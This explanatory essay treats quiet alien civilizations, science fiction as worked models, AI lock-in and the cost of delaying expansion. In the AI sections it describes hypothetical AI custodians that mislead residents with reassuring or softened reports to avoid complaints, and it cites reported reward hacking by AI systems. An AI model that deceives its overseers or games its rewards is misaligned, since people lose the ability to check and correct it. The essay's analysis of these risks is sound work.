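Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, use how rarely quiet civilizations become loud to estimate how common quiet ones could be. Loud civilizations expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they control. All others count as quiet, including those that die young and those that turn inward. If loud civilizations develop from quiet ones, and there are R quiet civilizations for each loud one, then each quiet civilization has a 1/R chance of producing a loud one.

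"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates the number of loud civilizations from the date of our own appearance. Humanity seems early if life had to pass several very unlikely steps, because far more time for such steps lies ahead of us. The paper proposes that loud civilizations will soon fill the universe, so a species like ours has to appear before then or not at all. On its middle estimate, R, the ratio of quiet to loud civilizations, must be over 10,000 for us to expect that even one other quiet civilization has ever existed in our Galaxy, and over ten million for us to expect one there now, if quiet civilizations last a million years.

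The second figure is too strict for a lasting inward turn. The required ratio is inversely proportional to a civilization's lifetime, and falls to the first figure for one that lasts indefinitely. We should therefore expect an inward-turned neighbour in our Galaxy only if fewer than about one quiet civilization in 10,000 ever produces expansionists. For comparison, a Twitter poll by one of the paper's co-authors gave a median of about 2.5 for humanity, or a 40 per cent chance of becoming loud.

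The model depends on strong assumptions, especially that we are typical of the species that could become loud and that we would have noticed a region such a species controlled. Ivliev accepts much of the framework but rejects the second assumption. If expansion can be quiet, the ratio limits how many civilizations expand visibly, but we can infer little from it about the others.

Loud civilizations may be on their way even though we see none. Hanson and colleagues calculate that they may already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe. If they expand faster than about a third of the speed of light, they would already have reached most of the places from which anyone could see them, and species like ours could not have appeared there. On this model, we could meet them in roughly 200 million to two billion years. An inward-turned civilization in our position would have to defend itself long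 before cosmic expansion isolated its cluster.

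## Science fiction as a set of worked models

Telescopes can at best detect that a distant civilization exists, but a few novelists have imagined life inside one carefully enough that we can read their books as models. The novelist makes some assumptions about technology and minds, then works out how people would live with them. This can expose a mechanism that a general argument missed, although the novelist chooses the outcome as well as the assumptions.

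### A sealed world with life inside it

The Australian novelist Greg Egan begins *Permutation City* (1994) with simulated people, called Copies, who live on other people's computers. They run seventeen times slower than real time, according to Egan's *Permutation City* page (2007). Farnell's *Attempting Immortality* (2000) adds that only the wealthiest run even that fast, while poorer Copies gather in "slow clubs". Anyone who retreats into a simulation on these terms depends on the price of computing and the goodwill of the computers' owners.

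Paul Durham, the main character, offers rich Copies a world called Elysium that nobody can switch off. Elysium is a cellular automaton, a grid in which a fixed rule determines each cell's next state from the states around it. It keeps building itself more processors forever. Durham needs a real computer only to start it, because the novel assumes what Egan calls the Dust Theory, which holds that nobody has to compute a mind's successive moments in order, or at all. If events scattered across the universe happen to fit together as the history of a conscious mind, that mind exists. Elysium therefore doesn't depend on a power supply that could fail, and it has no neighbours that could threaten it.

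Some residents also edit themselves to stay content. Peer, a stowaway, has a program that replaces his passions at random intervals, and he has carved 162,329 table legs with complete satisfaction. (Bostrom's 162,330th cup of tea may be a reference to this number.) He remains content, but by the end he has become a series of people connected by faint memories, and the man who chose this contentment no longer exists.

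Durham gives the residents an alien planet to encounter, simulated in a second cellular automaton with its own simplified chemistry. Evolution there produces the Lambertians, insect-like creatures that think in swarms. The residents introduce themselves as the planet's creators, but the Lambertians have found an explanation of their world that needs no creator. The physical laws of the Lambertians' world then start to override Elysium's. The grid shrinks, and the residents escape into another sealed world.

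Egan says in his notes, *The Dust Theory*, that he doesn't take the theory very seriously. He argues that if every arrangement of events that contained observers were real, far more observers would find themselves surrounded by chaos than in a universe as orderly as ours. He wrote the ending to dramatize his dissatisfaction with the theory, but has never managed to make the underlying principle precise. Farnell instead reads the book as suggesting that even minds freed from their bodies can't bear to live forever. Several characters do end or replace themselves, but Elysium collapses because its physics fails, and Peer seems happy enough.

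Even without the Dust Theory, a civilization that breeds intelligent life in its simulations, perhaps to relieve its isolation, faces a more ordinary danger. The simulated beings would share its hardware and might want more of the processors, which could cause trouble even if they never overturned its physics. Egan now regrets treating the idea of evolving minds in simulations so uncritically, because the process would make billions of sentient creatures struggle and die. A civilization that refused to evolve minds for this reason would also avoid competing with them for hardware.

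Durham also hopes to prove where his world came from. He starts it in a state that its rule could never produce, so that anyone tracing its history backwards would have to stop there. The mathematician Yair Glasner later pointed out the flaw to Egan. If a finite grid has N possible states and its rule never produces one of them, the N states have at most N − 1 successors. At least two states must therefore share a successor, and someone who finds the grid in that successor state can't tell which of the two came before. Edward Moore and John Myhill proved a related theorem for infinite grids. People in a sealed world could therefore know its laws perfectly and still be unable to work out how it began.

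### Software cities and an early warning

In Egan's *Diaspora* (1997), most of humanity lives as software in "polises", self-governing cities that run on small, well-protected computers. By 2975, their citizens can think 800 times faster than people with bodies, and the polises have accumulated about 740,000 subjective years of history. Each has a charter that sets out its aims and its attitude to the physical world. Konishi polis is devoted largely to abstract mathematics, and Carter-Zimmerman to physics. Many citizens think colonizing the Galaxy is fit only for "bacteria with spaceships", though a society of minds in robot bodies plans to visit the nearest stars.

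Anyone who dislikes a charter can move to another polis. This keeps each polis stable, because its critics leave instead of fighting for control. But it also brings together the people who care about the outside, who then have their own hardware and nobody to outvote them. Dealing with dissent this way makes it easier for members of an inward-turned civilization to defect.

The disturbance is the collision of two neutron stars, seven million years earlier than anyone predicted. An observer on the Moon works out that the gamma rays will reach Earth in four days. A polis citizen running at full speed experiences that as nearly nine years, but people with bodies have only the four days, and many of them suspect the warning is a trick. The radiation ruins Earth's biosphere, but the polises survive.

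Carter-Zimmerman then launches a thousand copies of itself towards the stars, because its best theory had failed to predict the collision and a simulation based on that theory couldn't explain why. In the novel, one of the copies is about ten centimetres long. If each copy had a mass of one kilogram and travelled at a tenth of the speed of light, their combined kinetic energy would equal the energy that the eight billion simulated minds in the earlier example use in a month.

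The same disaster sends one character, Inoshiro, further inward. Inoshiro had gone to Earth to warn people, and their deaths are so distressing that Inoshiro installs an "outlook", a package of self-reinforcing beliefs, and stops caring about the physical world. A friend tries to bring Inoshiro to Carter-Zimmerman but fails. A shock from outside can therefore make a retreat more permanent if people have the tools to edit away their distress.

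Egan's website has a collection of his interviews that opens with Farr's *Piffle interview* (1997). In one from 1998, he says he wanted the book to show dangers at both extremes. People who ignore the outside world expose themselves to its hazards, but abstract thought can also be the key to understanding that world.

Writers on the Fermi paradox have used Egan's *Diaspora* to illustrate disappearing civilizations, but only part of the plot fits. Larrey and Puleio call their thesis of virtual escapism "Digital Diaspora" after the novel, although its uploaded people send out a thousand ships. Prisco compared Smart's transcension to the Transmuters, an older species that left our universe and whose trail the novel's travellers follow. But as Farnell notes, the Transmuters eventually saw everything they wanted to see and ended their own existence. Of the two travellers who follow them to the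 end, one makes the same choice and calls it completion, while the other carries on with mathematics.

### Sublimation

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks wrote most of his science fiction about the Culture, a wealthy, peaceful society that people share with vastly more intelligent machines called Minds. In these novels, a mature civilization can Sublime, moving from ordinary space to hidden dimensions where life is said to be incomparably richer. *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012) follows a people called the Gzilt in the last weeks before they Sublime.

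Banks stipulates that a person who Sublimes alone will probably fade away, whereas a whole people can keep its character. Minds may manage it alone, but for a person the decision to leave depends on what everyone else decides. Suppose a fraction x of the population goes, going is worth vx to each person, and staying is worth s(1 − x). Going is better when x is greater than s/(s + v). If v is three times s, the threshold is a quarter. If people expect fewer than that to go, the plan fails, and if they expect more, nearly everyone joins.

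The plot depends on this kind of confidence. The Gzilt believe they are special because their holy book made scientific claims that proved correct. Shortly before the departure, representatives of another species try to confess that the book was their species' experiment, and a Gzilt warship destroys their vessel to keep the secret. Some of the Culture's Minds eventually uncover the truth but decide not to publish it, and the Gzilt leave on schedule. When everyone must make an inward turn together, its organizers have a motive to suppress doubts while people can still act on them.

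The Gzilt leave planets, ships and machinery behind, and two less advanced species, the Liseiden and the Ronte, compete for the rights to them. A departure could make the Galaxy noisier, because species that still want to use the powerful technology left behind would acquire it.

Sublimation is close to an absorbing state, since hardly anyone returns from the Sublime. One Mind in the novel has returned but can't give the others a useful account of what it was like, so people have to choose Sublimation on very little testimony. Banks's *Look to Windward* (2000) describes an exception, a species called the Chelgrians. Some of them Sublimed but kept in touch with those who stayed behind and continued to influence Chelgrian affairs.

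As in transcension, old civilizations that Sublime leave ordinary space and mostly fall silent, but Banks's civilizations go at different times and for their own reasons. The Culture has put it off for thousands of years, partly because its people think they can do some good where they are. The planets stay behind, so astronomers watching for worlds that vanish would miss the event. Banks comes closest to a universal law in *Look to Windward*, with the claim that a perfect artificial intelligence, built without its makers' biases, always Sublimes at once. His galaxy is nevertheless crowded, because new civilizations keep arising and many of the old ones stay.

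Like the Dust Theory, the Sublime frees people from needing matter and energy in ordinary space. In Banks's *Surface Detail* (2010), by contrast, several societies punish their dead in virtual hells that still run on physical computers. Opponents of the hells agree to settle the dispute through a simulated war, but when they start to lose, they arrange for the computers to be destroyed. They do this because of what is happening to the people inside, not to gain matter or energy. Any civilization whose simulations its neighbours found intolerable would face the same danger.

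### A city with a way out

Diaspar, the city in Arthur C. Clarke's *The City and the Stars* (1956), has been closed for a billion years. Machines store the pattern of every building and person and repair whatever departs from it. Citizens live for about a thousand years, return to storage, and later emerge again. Only a hundredth of them are awake at once, so each lives roughly once every 100,000 years. They amuse themselves with shared artificial adventures. The thought of going outside terrifies them, and according to their legends, invaders once drove humanity back from the stars.

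The designers distrusted their own work enough to provide for change. They created the office of Jester, whose holder may upset the city in small ways, and had the machines produce an occasional Unique, a person with no earlier lives and none of the usual fear. Alvin, the hero, is a Unique. He finds an underground transport system to Lys, a community of telepaths that has also cut itself off, and later an ancient starship. He discovers that the invasion never happened. Most of humanity's more adventurous descendants had left the Galaxy, and the people who were too frightened to follow built Diaspar.

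Uniques before Alvin had left the city without reopening it, so the device depends on chance, with odds the designers can set. If a Unique appears once every T years and succeeds with probability q, the city stays closed for an average of T/q years. With one Unique every 50 million years and a one-in-ten chance of success, the average is 500 million years. Unlike archived founders, who depend on their successors to wake them, a Unique appears automatically and can go outside and look.

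Clarke had to assume machines that last a billion years and still obey the original plan. He also assumed that a person without the others' fear would want to reopen the city, and would do it well. Real designers who used this method would give one unpredictable person the power to end everyone else's way of life.

### Hiding where time runs slowly

In the American writer Frederik Pohl's Heechee novels, which began with *Gateway* (1977), a species called the Heechee has vanished from the Galaxy and left its starships behind. The later books explain that the Heechee discovered an enemy that exterminates civilizations and hid from it in a huge black hole at the Galaxy's centre, taking stars and planets with them. Time runs about 40,000 times slower there, so the Heechee have lived through only about a dozen years while half a million passed outside.

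Slow time lets the Heechee outwait a danger without sleeping through it, but it puts them at a disadvantage in a fight, because a plan that takes them a year gives the enemy 40,000 years to respond. They also can't keep up with events. Within about a day of Heechee time, humans find the abandoned ships, learn to travel in them without understanding how they work, and spread to other stars. The equipment the Heechee left behind therefore helps to create a conspicuous successor while they remain hidden.

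The refuge wouldn't work under known physics. Nothing inside a black hole can keep its distance from the centre, and Pohl has to give the Heechee a device that lets ships come back out. A civilization could get the same slowing of time by hovering about 600 kilometres above the horizon of the real black hole at the Galaxy's centre, but it would have to resist a pull some 14 billion times the Earth's gravity.

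### What it takes to turn back

The novels differ in who keeps the motive and the means to leave.

| Novel | Who has a motive to leave | Who has the means | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Permutation City* | Everyone, once their world starts to fail | Durham and his associates | Escape into another sealed world |
| *Diaspora* | Carter-Zimmerman and volunteers from elsewhere | The same people | Some go out, others stay in |
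| *The Hydrogen Sonata* | Almost nobody, as far as anyone can tell | Very few who have Sublimed | A nearly permanent departure |
| *The City and the Stars* | A rare Unique | The Unique, using hidden exits | The city reopens |
| Heechee novels | The Heechee, if it becomes safe or urgent | The Heechee, with their special ships | They come out |

In *Diaspora* and *The City and the Stars*, a small group or a single person has the wish and the equipment to leave, and can turn back without waiting for the majority to change its mind. The others can respond afterwards. Elysium's residents have the motive and means to flee but nowhere outside to go, because Durham designed their world to need nothing from ours.

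We can't infer from these outcomes how often real retreats would end. A closed city in which everyone remains content for a billion years offers little plot, so authors nearly always add a disaster, a rebel or a stranger. Suppose 95 per cent of novels about retreats would contain a serious disturbance whether real retreats were fragile or almost unbreakable. Each disturbance we read about then multiplies the odds between those two possibilities by 0.95/0.95, or one, so the odds stay the same however many such novels we read.

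Egan is open about such choices. He concedes in *The Dust Theory* that some people who believed the theory would become passive, but says, "I chose the more interesting story." In the interviews that begin with Farr's, he says that much science fiction is biased towards disaster, and that even the most scrupulous writers make choices to suit the story instead of trying to predict the future. He also sees little point in writing a novel about minds whose experience readers would struggle to relate to. That preference is a second bias against stories about stable retreats, because people who had thoroughly remade themselves to suit a simulation might be the most likely to stay and the hardest to write about.

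A consistent story can show that a conclusion doesn't follow from its premises. *Diaspora* shows that "nobody sends ships" doesn't follow from "everyone has become software". Its example needs no exotic physics, only a way to launch small probes and some citizens who want to investigate a danger. Pohl's account of a civilization returning from a black hole is much weaker evidence that such a return is possible, because the return depends on a device he invented for the purpose.

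## AI-run civilizations and the power to turn back

Advanced AI might come close to supplying the billion-year machines that Clarke had to assume for his closed city. It could also reduce the effort needed to provide simulated lives, by designing the worlds and playing the friends and rivals in them, and do the outside work that Lem thought would stop if everyone entered the simulations. These abilities would make an inward turn easier to begin. Whether anyone could later undo it depends more on how firmly AI systems can hold a civilization to an old decision.

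### How AI could hold a policy fixed

In *AGI and Lock-in*, which Forethought dates to October 2022, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the most detailed case that this is possible. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically all the mental work people do, would make it feasible to preserve a detailed set of goals and to build institutions that competently pursue them for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

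Human founders die and their successors reinterpret what they wrote, but error-correcting codes can keep a digital file intact almost indefinitely, and could do the same for a dormant digital mind. Because a written constitution is ambiguous, an AI-run institution could also wake archived copies of its founders to interpret it.

The institution then needs staff who will act on the goals. This requires solving the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. An aligned system could be copied, and the copies wouldn't age or retire. They could check one another's decisions and restart any copy that had drifted from the stored original.

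Finally, nobody must be able to overthrow the institution. AI systems could serve as its police, soldiers and officials, so it wouldn't depend on people who might refuse an order. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suppose that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and give it the means to defend itself. If it also spread its facilities widely enough to survive local disasters, the main remaining threats would be other civilizations and the limits of physics.

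For an even chance of lasting a billion years, the combined risk of all failures must be below about 7 in 100 million per century. Storage can easily meet that standard, but it is much harder to show that interpretation and enforcement can. Suppose the founders' rule is that the civilization stays at home, and the custodians want to build an outpost to watch for asteroids. The restarted founders can say whether this counts as expansion, but they know only what the custodians tell them. As with the aestivators' guards, comparing copies won't reveal a flaw they all share.

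Restarting the staff also erases what the system has learned, apart from the notes it leaves for its successor, and those notes can drift too. Like guards forbidden to learn, the restarted system may then fail to cope with new dangers.

Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, listed lock-in among the weakest parts of his case. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he called his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and said it had no in-depth technical report behind it, only some informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in*, which Riedel co-wrote, is much more thorough, but it mainly argues that lock-in is feasible and says little about how likely anyone is to attempt it.

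The lock-in argument applies to any policy, including expansion. It supports the idea that one civilization could stay turned inward for a billion years, but gives no reason to think they all would. If civilizations lock in different policies, some will lock in settling the Galaxy.

### Choosing retreat or drifting into it

A civilization could openly decide to retreat and appoint AI custodians to run the power plants, repair the computers and watch the sky. At first it could easily return, since its people would remember the outside and the custodians could build a factory on request. But after a few generations, the residents might no longer be able to check the custodians' work. A resident who asked whether it was worth going out would have to rely on the custodians' answer. If the designers had trained the custodians to keep residents satisfied, that training would have rewarded reassuring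 answers whether or not they were true.

People could also end up in simulations without ever deciding to. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people might lose control of their civilization even if AI improves slowly and no AI system tries to seize power. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need them. About 60 per cent of US GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI does all this work better and more cheaply, companies and states that still rely on people will fall behind those that don't, and they will have less and less reason to look after people.

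Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and can therefore be less attentive to its citizens. Governments could tax AI companies and support people with the money, but people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them.

In the milder version of this future, people stay rich but lose influence. If the economy doubled every decade while people's wealth doubled only once in a century, their share of the economy would fall to about a five-hundredth of its original size over that century. In the harsher version, AI companies outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and even necessities become hard to afford. But thinking would still be cheap, so people might have plenty of entertainment in virtual worlds full of AI characters, and drugs that easily keep them in a pleasant state of mind.

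This could produce a virtual retreat that looks like Miller's Great Temptation but has a different cause. Miller's aliens prefer the imitation to the real thing, whereas these people might move into simulations because they couldn't afford to live well anywhere else. They might badly want to leave, but they would be unable to turn back because they would have no labour to withdraw and no army whose soldiers might take their side.

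They might also notice too late. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. Rising wages would therefore be poor evidence that people were keeping their role in the economy. Kulveit's group suggests more direct measures, such as AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

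*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted AI progress. If progress stalled while a few essential jobs still needed people, those workers could strike. Voters could also protect their influence while they still had it, although Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from automation to use their money to shape laws and public opinion.

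### What AI systems might do on their own

AI systems could replace people altogether and then turn inward themselves. At the end of the disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, almost all economic activity might go into AI operations, such as calculations that people can't understand and that serve no human purpose. This would be an inward turn in that most activity would be computation, but the computers would need vast amounts of energy and material, which would give the AI systems a reason to expand.

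Whether such systems would withdraw or acquire more resources depends on the goals that training gives them, which nobody can yet predict reliably. In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside evaluators kept finding systems that cheated on their tests, a behaviour called reward hacking. Cheating doesn't show that a system wants reward for its own sake, so it doesn't establish that the system would one day fake success permanently, like the imaginary agents with a delusion box. As with wireheaded agents, whether a system withdraws depends more on how far ahead its goal reaches and whether it can ever fully meet that goal.

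Training AI systems on long projects probably teaches them to acquire resources. A system that has to run a business for a year does better if it plans ahead, keeps backups and obtains enough money and computing power. It may learn these habits whatever its final goal is. Customers also select against withdrawal, because they stop using a system that ignores its work to enjoy a fake reward, and pay for more copies of one that stays useful. This selection would end if AI systems no longer had human customers, but they might still compete with one another for hardware, and those that had withdrawn would be at a disadvantage.

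Replacing a civilization's people with AI doesn't by itself explain the empty sky. The AI systems could launch probes as easily as their makers, so they would also have to stay at home in every case.

### How much waiting loses

By the time a civilization recovers the motive and the ability to expand, much of the universe may be out of reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates how quickly this happens if dark energy is constant. A signal sent from Earth today at the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light-years away. Ord calls this region the affectable universe and estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies.

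The region's radius, measured by the present distances of the galaxies, shrinks by about one light-year a year. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so the region loses about 3/(16.5 × 10^9) of its volume each year, or roughly one part in 5 billion, which is about three galaxies.

The table's delay and loss figures come from Ord. The last column shows how much more value the civilization would have to get from each remaining galaxy to make up for the loss, if value is proportional to the number of galaxies.

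| Delay | Reachable galaxies lost | Improvement needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02 per cent | 0.02 per cent |
| 100 million years | 2 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 1 billion years | 20 per cent | 25 per cent |
| 10 billion years | 80 per cent | 5 times as good |
| 150 billion years | All but the 55 galaxies of the Local Group | About 360 million times as good |

Civilizations with slower ships can reach far fewer galaxies, but delay reduces that number by nearly the same proportion as it does for those with faster ships. A civilization that turned inward for 100 million years, the average stay in the earliest example, could still reach 98 per cent of the galaxies it could have reached at the start. This assumes that no other civilization, such as the loud ones in Hanson and colleagues' model, had taken them first.

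An older argument seems to support much more haste. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live in our local supercluster, which he took to contain 10^13 stars. If computers around each star performed 10^42 operations a second and a human mind needed 10^17, the computers could together run 10^38 minds at once. About 10^29 potential lives would then be lost with every second of delay. Even if each star supported only ten billion people with biological bodies, the loss would be more than ten trillion potential lives per second.

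But Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because a disaster could prevent all of those lives. He reckoned that reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. With the yearly loss of one part in 5 billion, an even longer delay is justified. Raising the chance of success from 50 to 51 per cent improves the expected outcome by 2 per cent, which is worth a wait of about 100 million years.

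The starlight lost in the meantime hardly changes this for a civilization that, like the aestivators, can turn other matter into energy. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, rejects a "grand strategy of haste" because the relative loss is what matters, and it is very small.

Danger at home is a much stronger reason to hurry than the loss of receding galaxies. If a civilization has a one-in-a-million chance each year of destroying itself or losing the ability to leave, the expected loss is about 5,000 times the loss from receding galaxies. A civilization loses little by waiting only if it can stay safe and remain able to leave. Outposts elsewhere could reduce the risk, but they would also commit it to some expansion before it had finished deciding.

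A simulated civilization running at a million times human speed could fit a thousand subjective years of debate into less than nine hours. Even if it had to wait a thousand years of outside time for evidence, it would lose only one in 5 million of the galaxies it could reach.

Not everyone would count it as a loss if possible future people never existed. Bostrom considers person-affecting views, on which we owe consideration mainly to people who exist or will exist whatever we do. Someone with this view might still want rapid progress, so that people alive today survive long enough to benefit. Uploading would weaken that reason, because stored minds don't die of old age while their civilization decides what to do.

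### Keeping a way out

The designers of a retreat could schedule reviews by people whose preferences nobody has edited. Suppose reviewers meet every 10,000 years, and each review has only a 1 per cent chance of ending a retreat that was a mistake. A mistaken retreat would then last a million years on average, and the civilization would lose 0.02 per cent of the reachable galaxies. Even weak reviews could therefore prevent most of the loss, provided they continued.

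Reviews could easily become a formality if the reviewers depended on custodians for their information or had no power to act on what they found. Residents with edited preferences would see the reviews as a threat and might abolish them. The reviewers could also misjudge life inside the retreat, because people who have never experienced it may dismiss it too quickly, while those who have tried it may no longer be impartial. To make the reviews harder to abolish, the founders could have the retreat expire automatically unless the reviewers renewed it. Custodians determined to continue it would then have to forge a renewal, which is harder than skipping a review.

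A branch of the civilization could stay outside instead. Its members would have their own factories and first-hand knowledge of the world, and wouldn't need permission from anyone inside to use them. They might still be tempted to follow the others in, especially as their friends left. If ten branches each had an independent 50% chance of going in, the chance of losing all ten would be about one in a thousand, but it could be much higher because the same temptation would affect every branch. A branch that resisted would control the power supply of people who had given up running their own, and might become their rulers or use their hardware for something else.

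Probes could secure distant galaxies before cosmic expansion carried them out of reach, then leave them unused until the civilization decided what to do. Ord points out that an expanding civilization could postpone visible activity so that others wouldn't notice it until it reached their own galaxies, and such a reserve could be just as inconspicuous. The civilization would have enough energy to launch the probes, but its decision might not reach them, because signals from home can't reach a galaxy that travellers from home can no longer reach. If the probes travelled at nearly the speed of light and the civilization took a billion years to decide, the decision would never reach about a fifth of the galaxies they were sent to.

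Slower probes avoid this problem for a long time. At half the speed of light, they could reach only an eighth as many galaxies, but a signal sent at any time in the next 10 billion years could still catch up with them all. Faster probes would need either instructions for making decisions alone or people on board to make them. In either case, a probe able to defend a galaxy for billions of years could also settle it, and a small change in its goals might make it a rival. Holding matter in reserve also keeps it from any other species that might have used it.

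Custodians could have orders to wake or consult the residents whenever something important happened, but it is hard to decide what counts as important. Let p be the chance that an event needs the residents' attention, L the loss if the custodians wrongly ignore it, and c the harm done by disturbing the residents. The custodians should consult them when pL > c. If L is a billion times c, they should do so whenever p is above one in a billion, which might mean constant interruptions. The residents would probably raise the threshold, and after enough false alarms they might stop listening.

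The custodians could instead consult a few residents who take turns on duty. This would leave everyone else undisturbed, but a small group is easier to mislead. An AI system that had learned to avoid complaints could also describe a serious event so mildly that nobody objected to its plan. Independent sensors that residents could read directly would help, as long as some residents still knew how to build and test them.

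### Early decisions that last

The philosopher William MacAskill, of the research organization Forethought, has argued that decisions made early in the transition to advanced AI could shape the very distant future. The usual objection is that their effects will fade, as those of most past decisions seem to have done. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he replies that several sources of change could weaken within our lifetimes. AI-run institutions could keep their goals, leaders might not die, and people could choose their successors' preferences or keep their own from changing. New technology would also stop shifting the balance of power once a civilization had invented nearly everything it could.

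All of these would help an inward turn last. A society could lock itself in gradually by giving up its alternatives one at a time. It might put AI in charge of maintenance to save money, then close a spaceport that nobody used, and later edit out the restlessness that made a few residents unhappy. Each step could look reasonable at the time.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that society can't leave all such questions to wiser AI systems later, because some will need answers before then, including who may claim resources in space and how to treat digital minds. MacAskill uses "viatopia" for an intermediate state from which a society can still reach a very good future, without yet committing to one idea of what that is. A retreat with a working exit could be part of a viatopia, unless it removed its residents' wish to reconsider.

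This case for persistence is a forecast about institutions nobody has built. The same technologies could make the future less stable if many groups had them and none could dominate the rest. But MacAskill's argument doesn't depend on every early decision lasting. If there is even a modest chance that a decision about AI custodians will bind people for a billion years, it deserves more care than one the next government can reverse.

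### When staying in could be right

A lasting retreat isn't necessarily a failure. If people understood what they were choosing, could have chosen otherwise and lived well afterwards, it is hard to say whom they wronged by not settling other stars. On a person-affecting view, the people who might have lived there lose nothing by never existing. A civilization that stayed at home would also avoid founding colonies it couldn't control, some of which might treat their inhabitants terribly.

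The size of the loss depends on how value increases with resources. By the earlier estimate, the light of one Sun-like star could power about 2 × 10^25 simulated minds, and the affectable universe contains about 10^22 stars. If twice as many happy lives are always twice as good, a civilization that stays with one star achieves one part in 10^22 of the possible value. If value instead rises with the logarithm of the number of lives, it achieves more than half. Bostrom's argument about waste depends on a view closer to the first, in which at least some important part of value keeps adding up as the population grows.

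Even people who accept the logarithmic view of value have a reason to keep the exit open, because they may be wrong and keeping it open for a million years would lose very little. The stronger objection to a sealed retreat is that its founders can consent only for themselves, while their children will be born into a world somebody else chose. If those children can't find out what is outside or go there, the retreat is no longer freely chosen, however content they are.
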